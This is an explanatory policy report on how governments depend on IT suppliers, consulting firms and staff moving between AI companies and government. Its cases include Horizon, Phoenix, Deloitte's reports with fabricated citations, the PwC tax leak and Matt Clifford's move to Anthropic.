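The National Programme for IT in the NHS began in 2002 and was meant to give every patient in England an electronic record. The Department of Health awarded four suppliers five ten-year contracts for local records systems, worth about £5bn, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). Ministers announced in 2011 that they would dismantle the programme. A committee of MPs reported in UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) that the programme would cost at least £9.8bn and that its benefits up to March 2012 came to £3.7bn, about half of what the department had spent by then. The contractor CSC had agreed to supply 220 hospital trusts with a records system called Lorenzo, but the department now expected only 22 to take it.

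The committee blamed "poor negotiating capability" and weak oversight, among other things, and some of what the supplier knew never reached the public. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2008 email in which CSC's deputy head of testing told his chief executive that the project was on a "death march", adding defects almost as fast as it fixed them. Senior executives kept telling investors that Lorenzo was on track. The department would have had a better chance of learning about the problems if it had tested the software itself.

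But the lack of in-house knowledge was only one of several causes. Campion-Awwad and colleagues give as much weight to haste and an over-centralised design as to culture and skills. The programme had experience at the top, since its head, Richard Granger, had delivered London's congestion charge and was the highest-paid civil servant when appointed. Better engineers could not have made hospitals want a system chosen for them, and the department's bargaining position was weak partly because it could not deliver the 160 trusts it had promised CSC. Other parts of the programme, including a national network and an email service, did work.

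Canada's Phoenix pay system replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". A New Zealand government summary, Digital.govt.nz's *Phoenix payroll project lessons learned*, says incorrectly paid staff were owed about half a billion dollars. Lethbridge News Now quotes a Canadian minister's figures for replacing Phoenix of $280m from 2018 to 2023 and another $566m budgeted into 2027.

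Phoenix could not process requests for retroactive pay when it went live, and its executives had cancelled a pilot that would have tested whether it was ready. According to the auditors' report, quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *An 'incomprehensible failure'*, the department knew about many of the critical weaknesses before launch. In ITBusiness.ca's *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an 'incomprehensible failure'*, the auditor general says that executives put schedule and budget ahead of functionality and security, and that their decision to launch was unreasonable given the information they had. The project may have lacked technical knowledge elsewhere, but that was not what allowed the launch, and more engineers would have helped only if the executives had listened to them. The New Zealand summary recommends independent reviews at key decisions, above all the decision to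 go live.

Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, is the clearest case of an institution trusting its supplier's claims about a system. Supplied by the computer company ICL, which was later absorbed into its owner Fujitsu, Horizon produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. Margetts and Dunleavy note that hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run the branches, were falsely accused of fraud as a result. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu's assurances, and on a Fujitsu engineer's court evidence, that the system was sound. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. By mid-2025 compensation payments had passed £1bn.

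The Post Office's lack of technical knowledge contributed to the Horizon scandal, because it let the supplier, Fujitsu, judge whether Fujitsu's own system could be at fault. That doesn't excuse the Post Office's later conduct. In 2013 a barrister advised it that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, but it still defended Horizon in court until 2019.

### Rebuilding, and a new dependence

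In 2011 a parliamentary committee called the British government's combination of a few large suppliers and weak in-house skills a "recipe for rip-offs". *MPs publish report on Government and IT* (UK Parliament, 2011) reports that some sources claimed the government paid seven to ten times the commercial rate. The committee could not verify this because the government did not collect the necessary information.

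The main response was the Government Digital Service (GDS), a central unit that grew to about 800 people. Margetts and Dunleavy write that it sent mixed teams into departments to make small, achievable changes and encouraged departments to bring work in-house. For a time, no department could make a senior digital appointment without involving GDS's leaders. By 2014 the government's rules also allowed IT contracts over £100m only for exceptional reasons and ended automatic extensions. The rules stopped a company that provided a service to one part of government from also being the integrator there, the firm that makes different suppliers' systems work together.

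The ten largest suppliers' share of the market fell from 53% in 2013 to 39% in 2015. GDS then shrank, after its plans and budget drew the attention of the Treasury and the biggest spending departments. Margetts and Dunleavy credit GDS with bringing new expertise into government and saving £60m, which was little compared with the contracts it was trying to replace.

The United States began rebuilding its in-house expertise after HealthCare.gov, the website for President Obama's health insurance reform, crashed within hours of launch in 2013. Engineers from Silicon Valley helped rescue it, and some stayed on. The White House created the US Digital Service (USDS), which placed technologists in departments, while the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, set up a unit called 18F. According to a former member quoted in Communications of the ACM's *As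 Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, 18F built software for agencies and taught them to hire and oversee vendors. 18F had also published a much better template for the quality plans that Burton criticises.

In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed everyone at 18F. More than 20 technical staff resigned from USDS and another 40 were fired. In the same weeks the General Services Administration told agencies to justify their contracts with ten consulting firms that stood to receive over $65bn. Burton had welcomed the review, but he argues that the administration could not cut both technical staff and consulting contracts, because agencies had signed the contracts to make up for a shortage of government expertise.

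By then British departments were renting computing power and storage from cloud companies, where they used to own it or buy it through an integrator. Margetts and Dunleavy think this pushed some departments to improve their skills, because a cloud customer has to understand what it is buying. Chad Bond of the IT firm Zaizi is gloomier in *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025). He says that once the big contracts were broken up, departments had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves and never built the skills to do it. Their spending on hosting also became concentrated among a few cloud companies, so in his view they went from being locked in to integrators to being locked in to cloud platforms.

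Bond has an interest in this diagnosis, because his firm is one of the smaller suppliers that gained from the reforms, but independent evidence supports it. In December 2023 Amazon's cloud business began three contracts with HMRC, the benefits department and the Home Office, worth almost £894m in total. The average contract was nearly three times the £100m threshold. In a presentation, the National Audit Office (2025) listed the lack of an "intelligent client function", meaning staff able to judge and manage a supplier, among the weaknesses of government buying. It also said that officials underestimate the cost and disruption of switching suppliers, especially for software that the vendor runs and the customer rents. Governments get much of their AI in this form, on terms that can limit what they may inspect.

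### What in-house technologists would do

In their article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, researchers who have worked with US state agencies accept that private vendors will continue to do most of the work. They argue that no contract can specify everything in advance, so an agency needs people who can notice when a system is doing the wrong thing and say what it should do instead.

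Their main example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2023 it emerged that software in 29 states and Washington, DC, was checking eligibility by household, though the rules required checking each person. About 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost their cover. In one state, workers suspected that a recent change had introduced errors, but they had only anecdotes, which the vendor dismissed. The researchers later examined the data, which nobody at the agency had been able to do, and found a widespread pattern that only a bug could explain.

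Another state agency had hired a marketing contractor to advertise social services and wanted to know whether the advertisements reached different groups evenly, but the contractor held the data. One campaign was named after a method of bidding for advertising space that it did not use. Only one person at the contractor knew this, and it took months of questions to find out. When the agency tried to assemble its own data, some figures were wrong by a factor of 1,000. It then considered buying a commercial product, mainly because the product came with access to an engineer.

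A competent analyst would probably have caught the mistakes in these cases. But without a comparison to similar agencies that employed technologists, we can't tell from these cases how many such mistakes in-house staff would prevent, or at what cost.

Burton's plan is for agencies that a vendor has already captured. The agency first changes the existing contract to separate critical technical work from everything else, such as slide presentations. The incumbent vendor keeps the critical work, with generous extensions, but must document the system thoroughly and make it work without the vendor's own tools. An independent technical team with full administrative access monitors this work daily. Before the incumbent's contract ends, the team tries to run the live system without help for a few weeks. If it succeeds, the agency no longer needs the incumbent to run the system. Afterwards, the agency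 should own the source code and documentation and use shorter contracts, so that more than one vendor learns the system.

The trial run is the most useful part because it tests whether an agency depends on its vendor, which would otherwise be a matter of argument. It also needs skilled people. Burton would prefer a team of only federal staff, but concedes that an agency with enough skilled staff would probably not have been captured. His fallback is to hire another vendor and bar it by contract from later work on the same system. That removes one conflict of interest, but the agency must still choose the second vendor and judge its findings. Burton's lasting remedy is a large increase in technical staff across government, though in November 2025 he thought this was unlikely.

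## What happens when consultants advise governments on AI?

A department that lacks technologists can usually get some from a consulting firm within weeks and stop paying them when the work ends. When two South Australian universities merged to form Adelaide University, their vice-chancellors told a Senate committee that existing staff could not have delivered the project alone (The Point, 2026). Consultants also bring knowledge from other clients. A firm that has installed patient-sorting software in ten hospitals knows what tends to go wrong in the third month, which the eleventh hospital has few other ways to learn. Some clients mainly want an outsider's name on a recommendation, either as an independent check or to help them defend a decision they have already made.

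Consulting firms that advise on a project often hope to be hired to carry it out. Deloitte won a A$185m contract to manage the Adelaide university merger, which cost A$500m in total. Deloitte's chief executive for the Asia-Pacific region had sat on the council of one of the merging universities before the firm was appointed, according to InDaily's *Scathing inquiry findings put SA uni consultancy spends under spotlight* (2025). This does not show that he influenced the choice. But a firm that can earn this much from mergers has a reason to conclude that they are worthwhile, even if its analysts work carefully.

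Consulting firms also work for the companies that their government clients regulate. In 2022 the staff of a US congressional committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked both for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and for opioid manufacturers on related subjects. McKinsey replied that it had not advised the agency on regulatory policy or on particular drugs. Such conflicts are hard to remove because governments hire consultants partly for their experience with other clients.

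### Alliances with AI developers

Several of the largest consulting firms have commercial ties to the companies whose AI they may be asked to assess. In July 2023 KPMG announced that it would spend $2bn over five years on Microsoft's cloud and AI services, and estimated that this could bring it more than $12bn in new business. In May 2024 PwC announced that it would become the first reseller and largest customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations. In October 2025 Deloitte and Anthropic announced that Deloitte would make Anthropic's Claude models available to more than 470,000 staff and train and certify 15,000 of them to use the models.

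These arrangements create incentives of different strength. A reseller gains directly when a client buys the product. A firm with thousands of staff certified on one model gains when clients need help installing it, and those staff may recommend it simply because they know it best. The large firms often work with several competing developers, which weakens their reason to favour one product, but like rival vendors, they still have an interest in a sale.

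The same ties matter when the government regulates the release of AI models. A consulting firm that earns fees by installing frontier models would lose work if a regulator delayed their release, so it has a financial interest in the rules even if no developer pays it to lobby.

### Does consulting help?

Research on hospitals in England provides some of the best evidence on whether public bodies benefit from consultants. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) followed 120 NHS hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, over four years from 2009–10. The trusts spent about £1.2m a year each on management consultants, on average. Those that spent more tended to become less efficient, although some improved. The researchers estimated the average loss at about £10,600 per trust per year, on top of the fees.

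That loss is less than 1% of the fees, so the study is better evidence that consultants failed to save money than that they did serious damage. The study also didn't assign consultants to trusts at random. Trusts in trouble are more likely to hire them, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effects of the trouble from those of the advice. Some trusts may also have hired consultants for purposes that a measure of efficiency would miss, such as safer care.

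In a later paper, *The management consultancy effect* (2022), Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that hospital trusts' use of consultants led to further demand for them, which the researchers called "demand inflation". This could happen because consultants are good at selling follow-on work, or because trusts that give a task to outsiders never learn to do it themselves.

Consulting had a much better result in an experiment in India. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports that randomly chosen plants at large textile firms received free consulting, while comparison plants received only a short diagnosis. Productivity in the plants that got the full advice rose by 17% in the first year. Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than the hospital study, but the setting was more favourable. The researchers chose and paid the consultants, the advice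 concerned well-understood practices such as keeping track of stock, and the plants could measure whether it worked. A ministry taking advice on AI may have none of these advantages.

*The Big Con* (2023), by Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, makes the broadest case against consulting. It argues that governments learn by doing, so a government that pays consultants to do its work loses the chance to learn. It then hires more consultants because it has fewer people able to judge the next proposal. The book calls the industry's success a confidence trick because it depends on creating an impression of value that a weakened client cannot easily test. In a leaked 2020 letter, Theodore Agnew, then a Cabinet Office minister, made a similar complaint that reliance on consultants "infantilises the civil service" by depriving its brightest people of the most challenging work.

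Defenders of consulting reply that this reverses cause and effect, because pay limits and hiring freezes can leave a department without skilled staff before any consultant arrives. They add that banning consultants would leave the work undone. Some academics have also long objected to treating consultants as so powerful. Sturdy himself argued in *Consultancy's Consequences?* (2011) that both supporters and critics tend to exaggerate their impact on how organisations are run. Governments can also cut back when they decide to. The Cabinet Office says it reduced consultancy spending by more than £600m in a year, to the lowest level in five years, though a fall in spending does not show that officials took over the work.

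Both sides have a point, but whatever caused the shortage, a department whose own staff could learn from the consultants' work should put staff on the project and keep the materials. Mazzucato and Collington's argument is strongest for tasks that recur. Governments will have to judge AI systems for decades, so they lose more by outsourcing that skill than by hiring help for a one-off merger.

### The PwC Australia tax leak

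The clearest recent case of a consulting firm misusing a government's confidential information concerned tax. The Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a partner who led PwC Australia's work on international tax, about new laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. Collins signed confidentiality agreements but shared what he learned with colleagues. PwC used the information to offer American companies ways around one of the laws, which took effect in January 2016, and earned about A$2.5m in fees.

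The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, deregistered Collins for two years in late 2022. The affair became a national scandal in 2023, when the press reported the decision and a Senate committee published internal PwC emails. The committee titled its report *PwC: A calculated breach of trust*. PwC Australia's chief executive resigned, the Treasury referred the matter to the police, and the firm sold its government consulting business for A$1.

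The firm had real expertise, which is why the Treasury wanted its advice. The trouble arose because its clients included both the government writing the law and companies that would be subject to it. The leak would have been a serious breach even if all of Collins's advice to the Treasury had been sound. Whether that advice also weakened the law is a separate question.

A leak about AI rules could do similar damage. Suppose a government asked a consulting firm to help design its tests for frontier models, and the firm also advised a developer. If the developer learned what was in a test, it could tune its model to pass. Separate teams and confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, but PwC's partner had signed such agreements. A government is better protected if it keeps the final test questions to itself and bars anyone who advises on a rule from working, for a fixed period, for companies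 subject to that rule.

### Reports that nobody at the client had checked

Deloitte's recent trouble with governments began with carelessness. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the automated system of rules and software that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended.

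Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found references to works that did not exist. According to emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had never written, citing them on six pages in all. It also cited an article by another scholar that did not appear to exist and gave the wrong title for a real article. Fortune (2025) reported that the errors included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

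Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. The employment department had approved one use of generative AI, a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff corrected some errors in the output but missed others.

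In the same letter, Deloitte said it had told the employment department about the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this, writing that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price, and CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte had refunded it.

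Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations throughout. It carried out what it called an independent review, directed by its own chief risk officer, and told the department that the corrections did not affect them. It also said it had added the approved code-analysis tool to the report's methodology, but did not mention adding the AI that had handled the citations. The September letter said that staff had reviewed the AI's output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies, but in October the chief executive of Deloitte Australia apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

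The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar experience with a more expensive report. It paid Deloitte just under C$1.6m for a 526-page plan to address its shortage of nurses and doctors, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). In November 2025 a local news outlet, The Independent, found that the plan had at least four citations to papers that did not exist. Some supported conclusions about cost-effectiveness, and one named a nursing professor alongside several people she had never worked with. Deloitte Canada said it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations and had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations", not to write the report.

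The provincial government said it had directed Deloitte to confirm that the citations were accurate. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) describes emails showing that the firm also reviewed the government's draft press statement. On 20 November 2025 a communications official circulated a draft marked as approved by the health minister, her deputy and Deloitte. Less than an hour later the official wrote that "Deloitte has requested a small edit". The minister was not comfortable with the eventual version and wrote her own, which the government issued instead.

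The health department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm how long the review would take. Outsiders cannot tell whether the edit went further, because the government blacked out the drafts. Asking a contractor to confirm timing is reasonable, but the government was also supposed to judge how serious Deloitte's mistakes were. Letting Deloitte approve the government's statement made that judgement look less independent.

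The province's accounting watchdog found that it had no jurisdiction over a complaint because the government's contract was with Deloitte Inc., the consulting company, and only the accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, was registered with the watchdog. Many clients trust the Deloitte name because of its auditors, but the auditors' rules do not cover the consultants.

Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth. In October 2026 critics, first in a Reddit post, pointed out that the report cited sources that did not exist. Deloitte called these minor errors, and the government told it to correct and reissue the report. *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Guardian Australia then found wrong totals in an appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659m but were given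 as A$399m.

By late October the government was pressing Deloitte for a quick refund. It said it had been told that the errors did not change the report's modelling or findings. That may be true if the mistake was only in the printed table, but a gap of A$260m in a cost-benefit analysis needs more explanation than a wrong footnote does. Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The client therefore knew where to look for errors, but someone still had to check for them.

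AI may not be responsible for every such failure. In a NZ$435,000 report, Deloitte told Wellington's council that it had 330 more staff than it needed (News Wire, 2026). Council papers later identified double counting and an overstatement of NZ$21.5m. The claim about AI comes from the mayor, who did not say which parts of the report he meant. Double counting predates AI, and the council would have needed to catch it whether a person or AI had made the error.

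### Negligence and conflict of interest

The Deloitte reports are poor evidence that consultants bend advice to suit themselves. A firm gains nothing by inventing a book title, and the Australian report criticised the system of the department that paid for it. It found "poor documentation" and undetected "system defects", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reposted an article from the Australian Financial Review. Deloitte had won almost A$25m in contracts from that department since 2021, so it might have profited more from a favourable report.

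A conflict of interest is easier to imagine in the Perth case, since Deloitte had earned so much from the merger in Adelaide, but the published errors do not establish one. That would take evidence that Deloitte's analysis leaned towards a merger because the firm hoped to manage it. The two problems also need different remedies. Barring a firm that writes a study from follow-on work would deal with the conflict, but catching false citations would still require checking every reference.

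The governments accepted the reports without noticing the errors, the first of which were found by an academic, a small newsroom and Reddit users. Checking whether a book exists takes a few minutes and no technical training, so the governments missed the errors partly because they didn't check. They have since defended the parts of the reports that are harder to check. Newfoundland's health department says the lasting value of its plan is a model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect. A department would need its own analysts to know whether that model is any good. Likewise, someone would have to repeat part of the Australian code review to know whether its findings hold.

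All three governments relied on Deloitte to correct its own work, and none is known to have commissioned a new analysis from someone else. The cases cannot show how common such errors are, because outsiders discovered these only when they happened to read the footnotes.

Newfoundland has since changed its procurement rules. Brake quotes the responsible minister as saying that the government may now "investigate, approve, deny or modify" a vendor's intended use of AI, and may audit it. The right to audit is useful if the government employs auditors who can exercise it. A cheaper step would be to withhold a substantial part of the fee until a government employee has traced a random sample of claims to their sources and rerun the main calculation.

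### Consultants as teachers

Governments could also train their officials to ask better questions, but in the United Kingdom consulting firms will provide much of that training. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office awarded KPMG and EY contracts worth up to £456m (up to £319.2m for KPMG and £136.8m for EY) to train civil servants until March 2028, as Dunton (2026) reports in *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training*. The contracts cover the usual range of civil service training as well as several "priority skills", one of which is AI, so the total is not a budget for AI courses.

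Both contracts are direct awards, meaning the government chose the suppliers without a competition. It argued that changing suppliers would disrupt training shortly before a new in-house National School of Government and Public Services takes over. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, the deal is the largest with any of the four big accounting firms since the data company Tussell began keeping records in 2012. The previous National School closed that year. The Cabinet Office says the contracts are for training, not consultancy, and are much smaller than the roughly £2bn planned under the last government.

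Training raises less immediate concern than advice on a purchase, because a teacher does not recommend a particular contract. But officials who learn about AI through one company's products may gradually come to see those products as the norm and trust the firm that taught them. KPMG has an alliance with Microsoft, and EY also works closely with the company. The government has accepted a more direct version of this risk elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* describes an agreement under which a company that sells AI to the public sector will teach officials to use it.

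The KPMG and EY contracts would do little harm if the government approved the syllabus, owned the materials, and required the courses to use tools from several developers. The courses should also teach officials when to refuse a system, how to read a vendor's test results, and what to ask about failures. Trainers should not tell colleagues who bid for a department's work what they hear in class about its plans. The government already has some material of its own to build on, since *Artificial intelligence skills for all* offers civil servants free courses.

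The contracts would be more harmful if they mainly taught officials how to operate particular products, or if the new school opened late and the firms stayed on. The government extended an earlier KPMG training contract, worth £223.2m and due to end in October 2025, by six months for "business continuity" (Contracts Finder, 2024). If the school has no teachers or materials of its own by March 2028, the government will have the same reason to extend these contracts.

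## What happens when people move between AI companies and government?

Governments can also get expertise by employing people from AI companies. Many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them at one of a few developers, so a government that wants their help usually has to hire or borrow them from industry, and some will go back. This movement between government posts and the firms those posts deal with is called the revolving door. Its benefits and risks depend on which of several forms it takes.

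| Movement | What the government gains | What could bend judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment in: a company lends an employee | Up-to-date practical knowledge at short notice | Loyalty to the employer they will return to; confidential information they take back |
| Secondment out: an official works at a company for a while | An official who has seen how the company builds and tests its systems | The company's outlook; hope of a job there |
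| Hiring from industry | Expertise that the government manages itself | Shares, friendships and habits of thought from the old job |
| Part-time advisers | Senior people who would never take a full-time post | Outside interests that continue while they advise |
| Leaving for industry | Recruits who accept lower pay now because the experience helps them later | Hope of a job beforehand; use of contacts and inside information afterwards |

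An official's outlook is much harder to declare than a shareholding. Someone who spent five years at a developer may regard its internal tests as the normal way to test a model, even after selling every share. Kwak's account of cultural capture predicts this, and recruitment can spread one outlook through a whole agency. A researcher writing in ProMarket looked at the 2019 enforcement lawyers of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and could identify only five who had ever represented shareholders suing a company. Yet the SEC's leaders have long called such lawsuits an essential supplement to their own work.

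### Does the hope of a job make officials lenient?

Some of the best evidence that the prospect of an industry job can influence officials' decisions comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications, where the pay is much higher. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty, so examiners could not choose easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

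Examiners might have joined firms whose work they already admired, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs that examiners were trying to please possible employers. Examiners who left also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find jobs, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality. A tacit understanding would produce these results without an explicit deal.

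*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found nearly the opposite among SEC lawyers. It followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured how much the SEC collected in damages, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

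SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with a future employer at the median for such specialisation, one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This is probably because defence firms want people who know how to build a strong case, and SEC lawyers can show they know how by building one. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor harsher than the rest.

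Some outcomes were weaker, however, when the lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only what happened after the SEC filed charges, so it cannot detect a lawyer who favoured a future employer by not bringing a case.

The two studies differ partly because of what each employer wanted. A patent firm benefits directly from a lenient examiner, whose supervisor usually approves the decision with little scrutiny. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC can gain from tough enforcement, because companies that fear it need lawyers. One person can have both motives. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study in which credit-rating analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but their ratings were more accurate overall.

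Neither study covers AI, but they suggest where to look for leniency. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw that a developer missed has shown a skill that developers will pay for, so the hope of a job may encourage hard work. An official who privately decides not to ask for another month of testing is more like the patent examiner, because the developer benefits and few outsiders will know. That official may not want to antagonise any developer if only four or five companies are likely to offer him or her a job.

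People who leave government also take their contacts with them. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell immediately by 24% on average and stayed lower for a long time. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue also fell in a small number of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. The lobbyists still knew as much about making laws, so clients had apparently been paying for access. The study does not show whether that access changed any law.

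### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The British entrepreneur Matt Clifford advised prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI. He also wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out much of the UK's AI strategy. He was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI.

On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed whether he could remain at ARIA and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and further measures would stop the company from profiting from what he learned at ARIA. At the start of September he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs. According to a news report quoted by Penfrat (2026), he would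 lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to keep his ARIA post.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence and what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

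Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, because public criticism can make a post hard to keep even if nobody asks for a resignation. Onwurah said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

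McDonald replied to the committee on 18 September. He had agreed that Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might disproportionately benefit the company, even indirectly through the wider AI sector. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards. McDonald called them "a comprehensive framework" but asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest. He did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

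In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) argued that an Anthropic executive should never have had access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He also complained that British start-ups would have to compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who had the phone number of every senior politician who mattered.

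Neither Darling nor the committee offered evidence that Clifford had misused information or favoured Anthropic while in government. His new job does not show that he hoped for it when he wrote the action plan, just as the telecommunications commissioner's later career did not prove that he had sold his vote. However, the safeguards covered only Clifford's work at ARIA. Leaving ARIA ended the conflict between his two jobs, but the contacts he made as an adviser to two prime ministers are still useful to his new employer.

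### A director removed after four days

In the United States, a government expert seems to have lost his job because he had worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct its AI testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked there.

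The department's account was vaguer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, he was still completing the hiring process. His replacement, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned three months later.

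Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time over military use of its models, so the objection may have been to that company in particular. The same administration was recruiting managers from other AI companies and letting them keep their shares. If the concern had been a conflict of interest, Burns could have sold any Anthropic shares and stayed out of decisions about its models, though this would have been awkward for a director because Anthropic's models were among the most important for the centre to test. Removing him avoided that problem, but it deprived the centre of a director who had worked at two leading developers, and it may have discouraged others with similar careers from applying.

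### Executives in uniform and managers on leave

The US Army has gone much further in accepting outside interests. In June 2025 it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise senior officers. They included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta and the chief product officer of OpenAI. Three more executives joined in June 2026. Members serve at least 112 hours a year, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, and have advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones.

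The Army's description of its recusal rules has changed. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), an article by Military.com, reported that the first four executives would not have to stand aside from their companies' business with the Pentagon. A spokesman said they would not make purchasing decisions. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides interviewed strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it. By June 2026 the Army said that recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting members' financial interests, and that lawyers reviewed each assignment.

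That rule is hard to apply to general advice. Palantir's Shyam Sankar reportedly holds shares and options worth more than $200m, and his company has an $823m Army contract for intelligence analysis. He could stay out of every discussion of that contract and still persuade generals to rely more on the kind of software Palantir sells. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study were worried about this kind of agenda-setting. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a campaign group, has urged the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break federal conflict-of-interest law.

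The US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025, applies a similar idea to civilian agencies. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one or two years. Companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI help to train them and promise to consider hiring them afterwards. The companies also lend experienced managers, who take unpaid leave and can return to their old jobs.

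These managers do not have to sell their shares. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, says, "I know the ethics lawyers hate me," and says he is not worried about this. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan to let managers keep deferred pay, often shares that they will receive over several years. In Rogelberg's *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (2026), Kupor says the benefits of varied experience justified "some modicum of risk". He promised not to put former private-sector employees in a position to make procurement decisions.

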